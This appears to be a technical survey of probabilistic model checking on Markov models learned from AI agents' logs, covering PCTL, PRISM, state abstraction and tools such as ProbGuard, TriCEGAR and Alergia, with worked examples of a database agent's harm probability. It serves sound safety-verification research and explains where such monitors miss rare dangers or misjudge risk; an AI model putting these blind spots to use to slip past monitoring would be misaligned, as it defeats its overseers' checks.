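# Probabilistic model checking of behavioral models learned from AI agents

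## Markov models, temporal logic and what changes when the model is learned

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, for example to fail within an hour or ever enter an unsafe state. It uses a mathematical model of the system, usually a Markov chain or a closely related model, and covers every possible run of that model instead of sampling some of them. Engineers mostly use it on systems whose inner workings they know, such as communication protocols and randomised algorithms.

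Since 2025 a handful of researchers have tried probabilistic model checking on AI agents. An agent here is a program in which a language model (a neural network that produces text) picks an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result, and picks again until the task is over. No one has a ready-made mathematical model of such a program, so the researchers build one from recordings of its past behaviour. The result is a learned model, meaning that its states, its probabilities or both come from data, whereas a specified model is one that a designer writes down or derives from a known system. The calculations are the same for both, but a number computed on a learned model needs much more justification before it can be treated as a fact about the agent.

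### Traces, chains and decision processes

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, actions and observations from one run. For an agent that edits a customer database, the raw record might hold the user's request, every query the agent sent, every reply it received, and the text it wrote to itself in between. To build a small model from such a record, someone has to choose an abstraction, a function that maps the agent's full situation to one of finitely many states.

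A discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC, or simply Markov chain) consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities leaving any state add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and not on how the run got there, which is called the Markov property. The definition in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also includes a set of atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts such as "harm", and a labelling function that lists which of them hold in each state. A model checker needs both because properties refer to the labels. An engineer can therefore ask about harm without needing to know how many states carry that label.

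A small example with invented numbers will recur throughout. The database agent is always in one of four states. In W it is working normally. In U it holds write access that nobody has confirmed. In D it has finished the task, and in H it has done harm, such as overwriting records it should have left alone.

| From | to W | to U | to D | to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| U | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
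| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

D and H are terminal states: a run that enters one of them stays there.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of action in each state, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) treats an agent's tool calls as the actions and their results as random. For example, the agent decides to run a test suite, and the tests then pass, fail or time out. The database agent can also be modeled as an MDP. Suppose that in U it can either ask for confirmation, which always takes it back to W, or write immediately, which leads to D with probability 2/3 and to H with probability 1/3. A rule for choosing actions is called a scheduler (or policy), and fixing the scheduler turns the MDP back into an ordinary Markov chain. An agent that asks in 70% of cases and writes in the other 30% reproduces the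 row for U exactly: 0.7 to W, 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 to D, and 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 to H.

### Stating a property

Engineers use a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about how a run unfolds, to state the properties they want to check. The usual one for Markov chains is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. Abate's *PCTL Model Checking for DTMCs* gives its grammar, which has path formulas, which are true or false of a single run, and state formulas, which are true or false of a state. The P operator makes a state formula from a path formula. P≤p [ψ] holds in a state if the runs that start there and satisfy the path formula ψ have a total probability of at most p.

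Four of the path operators in *The P operator*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM, are enough for most safety questions. The last column gives the answer for the database agent when it starts in W.

| Operator | Meaning | Question about the example | Probability from W |
|---|---|---|---|
| next (X) | holds after one step | Will the agent be in U after the next step? | 0.10 |
| until (U) | the first condition holds at every step until the second one does, and the second does come true | Will it finish without ever having been in U? | 0.75 |
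| eventually (F) | holds at some point | Will it ever do harm? | 0.030 |
| always (G) | holds at every point | Will it stay free of harm for good? | 0.970 |

The operator "until" is written as a word below because its symbol is also the name of a state in the example. "Eventually harm" is shorthand for "true until harm", and "always free of harm" is the negation of "eventually harm", so a program that can handle "until" can handle all three.

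Adding a probability bound turns the question into a requirement. P≤0.05 [F harm] holds in W but fails in U, where the probability of harm is 12.1%. P≤0.01 [F harm] fails in both. Replacing the bound with P=? returns the probability itself. In a Markov decision process, that probability depends on the scheduler, so PRISM provides Pmin=? and Pmax=? to compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any scheduler can produce.

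### Computing the probability of harm

The probability that a run ever enters a given set of states is the reachability probability, and the way to find it is to look one step ahead. Write h(s) for the probability of ever reaching H from state s. In H itself the value is 1. In D it is 0, because no run leaves D. From W or U the run takes one step and then faces the same question from wherever it has landed:

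h(W) = 0.6 h(W) + 0.1 h(U) + 0.3 h(D)

h(U) = 0.7 h(W) + 0.2 h(D) + 0.1 h(H)

The first equation reduces to 0.4 h(W) = 0.1 h(U), so h(W) is a quarter of h(U). Substituting this into the second equation gives h(U) = 0.175 h(U) + 0.1, so h(U) = 0.1/0.825 = 4/33, or 12.1%. From W the probability is 1/33, or 3.0%. The figure for U is higher than the 10% in the table because an agent that returns to W unharmed may enter U again.

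In any chain, h(s) is the sum of P(s, s′) h(s′) over all next states s′. The checker must first find the states from which harm is unreachable and set h to 0 for them. Otherwise, the one-step equation for D would be h(D) = h(D), which is true for every number.

A four-state model can be solved with a few lines of algebra. For large models, Abate distinguishes direct methods, which eliminate unknowns as above, from iterative ones. A simple iterative method sets h to 1 in H and to 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly applies the right-hand sides of the equations. For W this gives 0 after one round, 1.0% after two, 2.3% after five and 2.9% after ten, converging to 3.03%. The intermediate values are also useful, since each is the probability of harm within that many steps. PCTL expresses this probability with a bounded form of "until".

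The decision-process version gives a range of probabilities. If the agent always asks for confirmation, it never does harm, so Pmin is 0. If it always writes at once, h(U) is 1/3 and h(W) is 1/12, so Pmax from W is 8.3%. The agent that asks 70% of the time has a 3.0% probability of doing harm from W. The maximum describes the worst possible decision-maker in this environment, which may be quite unlike the agent whose runs are in the log.

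### PRISM, Storm and where specified models come from

PRISM is the best-known program for such computations. Its development began in Birmingham in 1998 (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker 2024, *PRISM*), and by April 2024 there were more than 400 case studies. It is still in active development, and version 4.11 came out in October 2026. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, can read models written in PRISM's input language.

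The workflow in PRISM's *Introduction* begins with "a precise mathematical model" of the system. The user then writes the property in temporal logic, and the tool checks it against the model. Normally the designer builds the model from what they already know about the system. In a PRISM tutorial example, two identical processes share a critical section, a stretch of code that only one of them may execute at a time. A process in state 0 moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays in state 0. In state 1 it tries to enter the critical section, state 2, and succeeds only if the other process is not in state 2. In state 2 it stays or returns to state 0 with equal probability.

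The 0.2 is part of the system's description rather than a measurement, just as the coin flips in a randomised algorithm are part of the program text, so a modeller can copy it into the model. The University of Oxford's *PRISM* page lists many systems of this kind among its application areas, including communication protocols, randomised distributed algorithms and security protocols. It also lists biological systems, so a specified model need not describe something that people designed, but someone must know the mechanism well enough to write it down.

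### Why an agent's model has to come from its logs

An agent built on a language model has very little explicit structure for a modeller to copy. Wang and Wei (2025) point out in *ProbGuard* that conventional software has an explicit specification and fixed control logic, whereas an agent interprets a goal in ordinary language, makes up a plan and adapts it to the responses it gets. They describe the agent's choice of actions as an implicit random policy that depends on the history of the interaction. This policy is difficult to model because it exists only as the behaviour of the network.

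Given a text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, so a chain whose states were complete transcripts would capture its output exactly and have the Markov property. But that chain is far too large to use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, there are 10^50 different texts only ten fragments long, and an agent's transcript can run to many thousands. Koohestani also considers exhaustive verification of networks this large computationally infeasible. The network is also only part of the system. The rest consists of users, websites and databases, and nobody has written down the probabilities of their replies.

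A researcher can let the agent run many times and count the transitions. If the log contains 200 departures from U and 140 of them lead back to W, the natural estimate for that entry of the table is 140/200 = 0.7. If the right states are not obvious, an algorithm can try to infer them from the traces too.

### From black-box components to agents

This idea is older than language models. *Learning continuous time Markov chains from sample executions* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) gave an algorithm that builds a continuous-time Markov chain from sample runs of a system. In such a chain, the time spent in each state is also random. The researchers expected the algorithm to help verify black-box systems, whose insides the analyst cannot see. The main alternative is to skip the model and test the property directly on the traces, as the same researchers did in *Statistical Model Checking of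 Black-Box Probabilistic Systems*.

In *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) learned models from data because writing faithful ones by hand is slow and often unrealistic in industry, where old software and components from outside suppliers rarely have accurate, current documentation. They adapted an algorithm that merges states with similar futures. They proved that, as the number of traces grows without bound, the probability computed on the learned model converges to the true one for every property in linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the same "next" and "until" operators to describe single runs. The proof assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, that the sequence of labels always determines its current state, that the traces are independent runs, and that the length of each recording does not depend on what happened in it.

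The theorem does not extend to all of PCTL, because PCTL allows one P operator inside another. Mao and colleagues give a counterexample in which a system takes one step and then, with probability one half, moves to a state labelled *a*. The formula "after the next step, the probability of eventually reaching *a* is exactly 0.5" is true of that system but false of a learned model that puts the probability at 0.498, or at any value other than exactly 0.5. Requirements with some slack, such as "at most 0.05" when the true value is 0.03, do not have this problem once there is enough data.

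A year later, *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to decision processes and tried it on models of slot machines. Under its definition, a decision process satisfies a requirement only if the requirement holds under every scheduler. To learn such a model, whatever produces the traces has to keep trying every available action. An experimenter can arrange that for a slot machine, but the log of an agent at work holds little or nothing about the actions the agent habitually avoids.

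Researchers began applying these methods to agents built on language models in 2025. Koohestani learned a decision process from an agent's activity as the agent ran and passed the model to Storm. Wang and Wei learned a Markov chain and used PRISM to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happened. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fitted Markov chains to traces from seven agent frameworks and tested the fit statistically.

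There is little other work on this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for research on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents, and included 38 studies. Thirteen of these use temporal logic as their formal basis, and only one, Wang and Wei's, uses a Markov chain or Markov decision process. This count is a little low, because a repeat search in September found eleven more eligible studies, including Koohestani's. But the paper's discussion of open problems cites only Wang and Wei's study and Koohestani's as examples of probabilistic model checking for agent plans. There is therefore little experimental evidence on real agents, and much of the theory comes from work on simpler systems.

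### From the model to the agent

In the example, the model checker's result of 3.0% means that runs of the chain starting in W reach H with probability 1/33. The chain M therefore satisfies a 5% limit on the probability of harm, written M ⊨ P≤0.05 [F harm], where ⊨ means "satisfies". Whoever deploys the agent wants the same statement about the agent itself, which no model checker can supply. For a protocol, whether a result about the model also holds for the real system depends on whether the designer wrote the rules down correctly, and a colleague can check the model against the protocol's published standard. For a learned model, it depends on conditions like those in the 2011 theorem: unlimited data, states that can be identified from the logs, and a data source that doesn't change. Actual logs fall short of these conditions in three ways.

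1. There is too little data. An average run of the example visits U about 0.3 times, so a log of 66 runs contains about 20 visits, of which two end in harm. If one of the visits that ended in D had ended in H instead, the estimated harm probability from W would be 4.5%. With one harmful visit fewer it would be 1.5%. The checker solves the equations perfectly in each case.
2. The states omit relevant history. The chain gives an agent in U a 12.1% chance of doing harm whatever came before. A real agent whose user has already refused confirmation twice may act quite differently from one that has only just obtained write access. If U covers both, 12.1% is a blend of two risks and may be wrong for each.
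3. The agent changes after the learning. Its developer installs a newer language model, rewrites the instructions or connects another tool, and the log then describes an agent that no longer exists. If the new version does harm in U with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and finishes correspondingly less often, the true figure from W is 6.1%, while the stored chain still gives 3.0%. Koohestani makes a similar point about proofs in general: one that holds before deployment can lapse once the agent meets the real world.

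More data narrows only the first gap, the estimation error. Wang and Wei note that their statistical guarantee bounds this error but not the error caused by an inadequate abstraction. If the states are badly chosen, a larger log gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Splitting U into several states according to what happened earlier can improve the abstraction, but it spreads the same 20 visits over more rows of the table and makes each row less certain. Waiting for a longer log reduces that uncertainty, but by then the oldest traces may come from a version of the agent that is no longer in use.

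## Defining the model's states from facts in the agent's log

The database agent had four predefined states. A real log has only tool calls, replies and the values of program variables, so the engineer has to choose an abstraction that maps these to states.

The usual method is predicate abstraction. A predicate is a yes-or-no fact about the agent's situation, such as whether the agent has write access. The engineer chooses n predicates, and situations with the same n answers share a state, so the model has at most 2^n states. Ten predicates allow 1,024 states and twenty allow more than a million, most of which would appear rarely or never in an ordinary log.

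### The stove and the kitchen

Wang and Wei illustrate their monitor, ProbGuard, with a household agent that must not stay out of the kitchen for a time T or longer while the stove is on. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the formal statement of this rule: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and at least T has elapsed. These three predicates give eight combinations, and the only unsafe one is where the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and at least T has elapsed.

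Some of the eight can never occur. Suppose the clock runs only while the stove is on and the agent is away, and otherwise stands at zero. The third predicate can then be true only in the unsafe combination, which rules out three others and leaves five. The engineer can rule out transitions too. Suppose the agent does one thing per step, nobody else touches the stove, the agent has to be in the kitchen to operate it, and T is longer than a single step. These are the transitions that remain:

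| State | Stove | Agent | T elapsed | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | in kitchen | no | 1, 2, 5 |
| 2 | on | in kitchen | no | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | on | away | no | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 (unsafe) | on | away | yes | 2, 4 |
| 5 | off | away | no | 1, 5 |

The constraints reduce the possible transitions between the eight states from 64 to 13. ProbGuard's default estimate gives every permitted transition some probability, even one that never occurs in the log, so without the constraints the model could go straight from a cold stove to the unsafe state.

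But each constraint is an assumption about the world. ProbGuard's formula sets the probability of a forbidden transition to zero even if the log contains that transition. If a guest can turn on the stove while the agent is away, the step from state 5 to state 3 can happen, and a model that forbids it makes state 5 look safer than it is.

For each new domain, the engineer supplies the safety property, the rules for valid transitions, and the code that computes the predicates from the raw situation. Wang and Wei needed only about 200 lines of Python for the household agent and 250 for a self-driving system, but a new tool or sensor can invalidate any of that code.

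AgentGuard, Koohestani's earlier tool, leaves even more to the developer, who lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a call that reports each transition. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. RepairAgent has built-in stages, such as "Collect information" and "Try to fix the bug", which the configuration can reuse as states. The developer would have to invent states for an agent without such stages.

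### Why the property's own predicates are not enough

A property specifies the harm, but usually not the facts that lead up to it or prevent it. For the database agent, the property "eventually harm" supplies one predicate and hence two states, "harm" and "no harm yet", the second of which includes W, U and D. Runs in the log average 3.3 steps, and one in 33 ends in harm, so the estimated chance of moving to "harm" is 0.9% per step. Because no state represents a finished task, this chance applies at every step until the run reaches "harm", and the model's probability of eventual harm is 1 instead of 3.0%.

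Adding the predicate "finished" brings the risk for a run from the start back to 3.0%. But W and U still share a state, so the model cannot show that the risk rises to 12.1% once the agent holds unconfirmed write access.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) found the same thing in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*. They learned Markov chains from traces of standard benchmark systems and a simulated water treatment plant. When the only predicate came from the property being checked, every learned model gave a probability of 1, although the actual probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.64. Their own method, LAR, starts from that predicate and adds others as needed.

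### Growing a decision tree from the log

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the predicates from the log so that developers don't have to write state definitions. At each tool call, the program records the tool's name, arguments and result, along with a snapshot of selected variables. Some variables describe the task and never change during a run. Others are workflow flags, such as whether the tests have passed, or running statistics, such as the number of steps and errors so far. In the prototype, the developer still selects which variables to record.

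The program then generates candidate predicates for each variable based on its type. For a number it tries thresholds based on the recorded values, for a flag it tests whether the flag is true, and for a collection it tests the size or whether the collection is empty. Predicates on the meaning of text are still in development. This is a serious gap for an agent built on a language model, since the user's instructions and the agent's own reasoning are text. For now they can affect the states only through numbers or flags that the developer records.

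A decision tree selects among the candidates. All snapshots start in one group, and the algorithm splits the group by the predicate that reveals most about which tool the agent calls next. The measure is information gain, which builds on entropy. If a fraction p_a of the snapshots in a group B precede a call to tool a, the entropy of the group is

H(B) = −Σ p_a log₂ p_a

It is 0 bits if the next tool is always the same and 1 bit if two tools are equally likely. The information gain of a predicate is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it, weighted by group size:

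IG = H(B) − (|B_true|/|B|) H(B_true) − (|B_false|/|B|) H(B_false)

Take an invented log of 40 snapshots from the database agent, which can query the database, ask the user for confirmation or write.

| Snapshots with | next: query | next: ask | next: write |
|---|---|---|---|
| no write access, up to 100 rows selected | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| no write access, over 100 rows | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| write access, up to 100 rows | 0 | 8 | 8 |
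| write access, over 100 rows | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Half the snapshots precede a query, a quarter precede a question and a quarter precede a write, so the entropy of the next tool is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Splitting by write access produces one group of 20 in which the next tool is always a query (0 bits) and another group of 20 in which it is a question or a write equally often (1 bit). The average entropy is 0.5 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Splitting by "over 100 rows" gains nothing, because both groups have the same 2:1:1 mixture as the whole log.

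The algorithm therefore splits by write access and repeats the procedure inside each group. It stops when no candidate's gain exceeds a set minimum, which is meant to keep it from fitting chance patterns in a small log. Here it stops after one split because splitting either group by the number of rows would yield no gain. The two final groups, the leaves of the tree, become the states of a Markov decision process, and the tools become its actions. The program estimates the probability of each next state from the counts in the log.

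The version of the procedure in the paper's appendix can split on a variable only once along any branch. It therefore cannot define a state such as "between 10 and 100 rows", which needs two thresholds on one number.

TriCEGAR also keeps a prefix tree, which stores every sequence of states and tool calls that has begun a run. It links each leaf to its recorded situations, and the refinement step uses it to check whether a path through the model has occurred in a run.

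### Whether a counterexample is real

The CEGAR in TriCEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for checking hardware and software designs. The full model of such a design exists but is too large to check directly. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues merge its states into a much smaller abstract model, which allows a step whenever at least one of the merged states allows it. The abstract model contains every behaviour of the original and usually some extra ones, so a requirement on all runs that holds in the abstract model also holds in the original. If the requirement fails in the abstract model, the model checker returns a counterexample, a path that breaks the requirement, but the original model may not contain that path.

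Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. An abstraction merges green and yellow into "go". Because the real light can change from green to yellow, the abstract light can stay in "go" forever, which violates the requirement that it always returns to red. To test this counterexample, the algorithm follows it through the full model. The path goes from red to green to yellow, but yellow leads only to red, so the path cannot stay in "go". The counterexample is therefore spurious, meaning that the real system cannot produce it. The algorithm then splits "go" to separate yellow from green and checks again. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, Clarke and colleagues needed three such refinements and found a previously unknown bug.

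TriCEGAR has no full model to check a counterexample against, so it uses the log. If no recorded run supports the steps of the counterexample, the program labels it "unsupported-by-log", finds the earliest point where it departs from the recorded runs, and splits the state there, again by information gain on the next tool. TriCEGAR gives unobserved transitions zero probability, so each step of a counterexample has occurred in the log, but there may be no single run that contains the steps in that order.

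Suppose the database agent can get write access either from the user or by finding a colleague's leftover password. In some logged runs, the user granted access and the agent then wrote immediately and did harm. In all five logged runs with the leftover password, the agent asked for confirmation first. A model that uses a single state U for both cases includes a path from the leftover password to harm. No logged run matches this path, so TriCEGAR would treat it as spurious and could split U by how the agent got access, giving a model in which the leftover password never leads to harm.

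That may be correct, but if the agent does harm in one in ten such cases, there is still a 59% chance that five cases contain no harm and a 12% chance that twenty contain none. In Clarke and colleagues' method, a path that is absent from the full model is proven impossible, whereas a path that is absent from a log has only not happened yet. Refining the model from the log can therefore remove a real danger because there is too little data.

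Koohestani and colleagues use the test to decide where to refine. They claim that if the property holds on the model, then all observed traces satisfy it, but they don't claim completeness for runs outside the log. For a plain safety rule, an engineer could learn as much by searching the log for violations.

The prototype builds the initial tree, rebuilds the model periodically as traces arrive and passes it to the model checker Storm, but the paper leaves probabilistic refinement to future work. Such refinement is harder than in the traffic light example because a single path is rarely probable enough to exceed a limit such as 5%. The counterexample is usually a set of paths whose probabilities add up to more than the limit, and the program has to work out which states contribute most to the excess. In a trial on simulated file operations, the prototype's anomaly alarm produced many false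 positives. The paper attributes them to states that are too coarse, but whether refinement would fix this is unknown.

### Testing the counterexample on the real system

LAR completed the whole loop ten years earlier, on systems without a language model, and has a better test for spurious counterexamples. When the learned chain's probability exceeds the limit, LAR runs the real system again and counts how often the new runs follow the paths in the counterexample. It uses a sequential statistical test to determine when it has enough runs to tell whether the total probability of those paths is above the limit. In the experiments, Wang and colleagues set the permitted error rate to 5% in each direction.

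If the counterexample is spurious, LAR finds the transition whose probability in the model most exceeds its frequency in the traces. It collects the recorded situations in which the system took that transition and those in which it did not. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then fits a linear boundary between the two groups, and this boundary becomes a new predicate. For an anonymity protocol with 32 logged variables, the first new predicate compared two bookkeeping variables and gave the model a terminal state, as "finished" did for the database agent. The final chain had six states and gave a probability of 0.155, while the actual probability was 0.146.

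An agent's developer could do the same in a sandbox, using a copy of the real database. In the leftover-password case, fifty staged runs would be far more informative than the five in the log. Staged runs take time and money, and the sandbox has to resemble the real setting, but I see no comparable way to tell an impossible path from a rare one.

LAR checks a result against the real system only when the learned chain exceeds the limit. When the chain stays within the limit, LAR reports the property as verified, provided that the model is correct. Errors that make the system look safe enough to meet the limit therefore go unchecked. For one configuration of the water treatment plant, the final model put the probability of the raw water tank running too low at 0.23, while long simulations put it at 0.33. With a limit of 0.3, LAR would report the property as verified even though the simulated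 plant exceeds the limit. Any loop that refines the model only after a failed check has this bias, including the one planned for TriCEGAR.

LAR also assumes that the system is deterministic once all its variables are known, so that some combination of variables explains why it took a transition in one case and not in another. But a language model usually samples its output at random, so an agent can choose different tools from two identical snapshots, and no predicate can separate the two cases. When LAR finds no adequate boundary, it tries the next most suspicious transition. If it runs out of transitions, it reports that verification was unsuccessful.

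### What the states should predict

TriCEGAR splits by the next tool because every log records it and nobody has to label outcomes. But a state that predicts the next tool well may predict harm badly. Suppose two runs in the 40-snapshot log ended in harm, both because the agent wrote to more than 100 rows. Each contributes one snapshot from before the agent had write access and one from just before the write. The same formula, applied to whether the run ends in harm, reverses the ranking of the two predicates:

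| Predicate | Gain about the next tool | Gain about eventual harm |
|---|---|---|
| write access | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| over 100 rows selected | 0 bits | 0.27 bits |

The tree keeps the first predicate and discards the second, so the resulting model gives every write a 2 in 10 chance of doing harm, regardless of its size, although both large writes in the log did harm and none of the eight small ones did.

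The next tool is also an odd target for a decision process, which leaves the choice of tool open. The probabilities in a decision process describe only what happens after a tool is called, so for any given tool, all situations grouped into one state should have the same chance of each outcome. Koohestani and colleagues classify their abstraction as "model-irrelevance", a type that requires this. Information gain on the next tool measures how well a fact predicts which tool the agent will call, which does not ensure that situations in the same state have the same outcome probabilities.

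Their appendix lists eventual violation of the property as an alternative target. That target is difficult to use because harm is rare and someone has to recognise it. Every tool call gives an example of which tool comes next, but two harmful runs are very little to learn from. If both happened on a Tuesday, the day of the week might separate them from the other runs just as well as the number of rows does.

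*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for a short summary of the history that lets a fixed reference agent perform its tasks about as well as before. This goal is less directly related to safety, because the summary could omit that the user never confirmed a change if the agent completes the task equally well without that fact.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose categories from the traces of an agent that breaks into deliberately vulnerable computers. The model names the kinds of action and result in the traces, merges duplicates and then labels every step. This method can handle the text that TriCEGAR's predicates cannot yet use, and it produces meaningful labels such as "exploitable sudo" (a misconfigured administrator command). However, the same language model also ran the agent, so a danger it failed to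 recognise while acting could also be missing from the labels.

A developer who cares about harm could combine the targets. The tree would split first by the predicates in the safety property, so that no state mixes harmful and harmless situations. It would then split by eventual harm where the log has enough bad runs, and by the next tool elsewhere. Even then, the tree can split only by facts in the snapshots. The log records the user's earlier refusals only in its sequence of events, so the tree cannot take account of them unless some variable counts them.

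## Inferring states from the order of events

A learned model can have separate states for an agent whose user has already refused twice and an agent that has just obtained write access, even if no variable counts the refusals. The learning algorithm then has to infer the states from the order of events. State-merging algorithms put two histories into the same state if roughly the same events tend to follow both. The engineer still chooses a label for each step, such as "query" or "write", but no longer defines the states.

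### Merging histories with similar futures

Carrasco and Oncina published the best-known of these algorithms, Alergia, in 1994. It first arranges the traces in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one exact history from the start of a run, and stores how many runs had that history and which labels came next. Suppose the database agent's log contains only the labels W, U, D and H, and every return from U to W means that the user refused to confirm a change. Here are invented counts for three nodes that end in U:

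| History | Runs | next W | next D | next H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W U | 200 | 140 | 40 | 20 |
| W W U | 100 | 66 | 22 | 12 |
| W U W U W U | 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The tree reproduces the log exactly but predicts nothing beyond it, and it can be very large. When Mao and colleagues recorded five million symbols from a simulated slot machine, the tree had more than 1.1 million nodes, although the machine had only 1,727 states.

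Alergia therefore looks for nodes to merge. It compares two nodes with the same label by taking, for each possible next label, the difference between the two observed frequencies. In the 2012 version by Mao and colleagues, the nodes pass if every difference is smaller than

(√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) × √(½ ln(2/ε))

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs that continued from each node and ε is a setting between 0 and 1. The limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability.

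With ε = 0.05 the second factor is 1.36, so the limit for the first two histories is (0.071 + 0.1) × 1.36 = 0.23. Their frequencies differ by 0.04 for W and by 0.02 for D and H, so the histories pass. The nodes that follow them must pass the same test, label by label, down to the ends of the tree. If they do, Alergia redirects the transition into the second node to the first, and adds the counts of the two nodes and of everything below them. The merged U has 300 visits, of which 206 lead to W, 62 to D and 32 to H. Merging a node with one of its own ancestors creates a loop, so a finite chain can produce runs of any length.

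The algorithm works outwards from the root, which is the first accepted state. It repeatedly takes an untested node that directly follows an accepted state and compares it with all accepted states. If it finds a match, it merges the two. Otherwise, the node becomes a new accepted state. When no untested nodes are left, Alergia divides each count by the total for its state. The merged U leads to W with probability 0.687, to D with 0.207 and to H with 0.107.

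The third history in the table should have its own state, because after two refusals the agent did harm in 40% of cases instead of 10%. But with only 20 runs, the limit on the difference is 0.40, and the largest difference from the first history is 0.30, so the nodes pass. U becomes a single state with 40 harmful outcomes in 320 visits, or 12.5%, whatever the user said before. At the same frequencies, 45 runs would have kept the two histories separate. Even 20 runs is a generous assumption, since only about one run in 2,000 begins with W U W U W U in the original four-state chain.

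With a large enough log, the test on later nodes would also separate the W after two refusals from the W at the start, because different events follow once the agent regains write access. The finished chain would then have a separate W and U for zero, one and two refusals, so its states would reflect past refusals that no variable recorded.

The setting ε limits the chance of wrongly keeping apart two nodes that belong together, but not the chance of wrongly merging two that differ, which can hide a dangerous situation inside a mostly safe state. Nodes with little data almost always pass the test for merging, and a node with no data always passes. The problem is worse when harm is rare. To separate a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance at ε = 0.05, the test needs about 18,400 runs through each node.

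### What convergence in the limit leaves open

These errors disappear as the log grows without bound. Mao and colleagues used this in 2011 to prove a convergence theorem for a variant of Alergia with a slightly different test. They showed that, with probability 1, there is some log size beyond which the learned chain always has the right states and transitions, if states with identical futures count as one.

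The theorem does not give that log size, and an engineer cannot tell whether a given log is large enough. The proof also requires a setting that favours merging, although Mao and colleagues note that other settings may work better on small logs. In practice they try many settings and keep the model with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit to the data and penalizes model size. A separate state for a rare danger improves the fit only slightly, so the model with the best score can lack that state.

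If the labels observed so far do not determine the system's current state, the guarantee covers only properties with a step limit, such as "harm within 20 steps", and no longer covers "harm eventually".

### Learning decision processes

The 2012 algorithm, IoAlergia, learns Markov decision processes from traces that alternate between actions and results. When it compares two histories, it tests the results of each action separately. If the agent never took some action after one of the histories, the test passes for that action. If the histories are then merged, the merged state's outcome probabilities for that action come entirely from the other history.

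Mao and colleagues tested IoAlergia on slot machines whose player chooses which of three reels to spin. For the smallest version, 640,000 recorded symbols were enough to find all 437 states. They then built a machine in which the second reel had two kinds of "bar" that looked the same but affected the other reels differently. The learned models still approximated the highest and lowest chances of winning each prize well. But once the first two reels showed bars, the true maximum chance of a third bar was 0.30, and the learned models gave a maximum between 0.03 and 0.07. A learned model can thus be nearly right about whole runs but badly wrong when used to predict the rest of a run from a particular point, as a runtime monitor must do.

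### Choosing the experiments

IoAlergia learns only from what the log contains. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*, instead let the algorithm choose what to try next. They adapted L\*, Angluin's method for learning deterministic automata by asking questions about them. Their version must be able to reset the real system to its initial state, perform an action and observe the result.

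The algorithm keeps a table with histories as rows and short sequences of further actions as columns. Each cell holds counts of the results that followed. Histories with the same last result share a state if a Hoeffding test finds no difference between their rows. The algorithm builds a provisional model from the table, in which transitions with too little data lead to a state called "chaos". It then repeats the experiments it has tried least often. It also steers the real system towards randomly chosen states of the model, looking for results the model does not allow, and adds any history that exposes an error to the table. This method also converges to the correct model in the limit.

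The experiments used systems whose true models were known and gave both algorithms about the same number of recorded results. The probabilities below are the highest that any scheduler can achieve.

| System | Quantity | True model | L\* version | IoAlergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | states | 35 | 35 | 21 |
| | robot reaches the goal within 11 steps | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.231 |
| Second grid world | states | 72 | 72 | 31 |
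| | robot reaches the goal within 14 steps | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.021 |
| Coin-flipping protocol | states | 272 | 163 | 94 |
| | first process ends on heads, second on tails | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |

IoAlergia learned from random actions, which probably seldom took the robot as far as the goal. Choosing the experiments solved that problem, but not the one in the last row. The protocol there is supposed to make two processes agree, and both learned models give a probability of zero for a disagreement that can occur with probability 0.107. Tappler and colleagues explain that learning never reached many of the protocol's states because runs of limited length very rarely get to them. If the disagreement were the unsafe outcome, a model checker would find no risk in either model.

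To use this method on an agent, a tester would supply the user's messages and the tools' replies, and restore the sandbox before every run. The L\* version needed about 390,000 traces for the first grid world, and the full computation took two minutes. At ten cents a run, that many agent runs would cost about $39,000.

### Chains learned from 20 runs

Two papers from August 2026 infer states from fixed sets of traces of agents built on language models. For ATLAS, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recorded 20 runs of their break-in agent on each of 12 virtual machines, with up to 20 turns per run. After the language model sorts the steps into categories, Alergia learns a separate Markov chain for each machine. The chain's states are labeled with pairs of an action category and an observation category and, at the end of a run, with the outcome.

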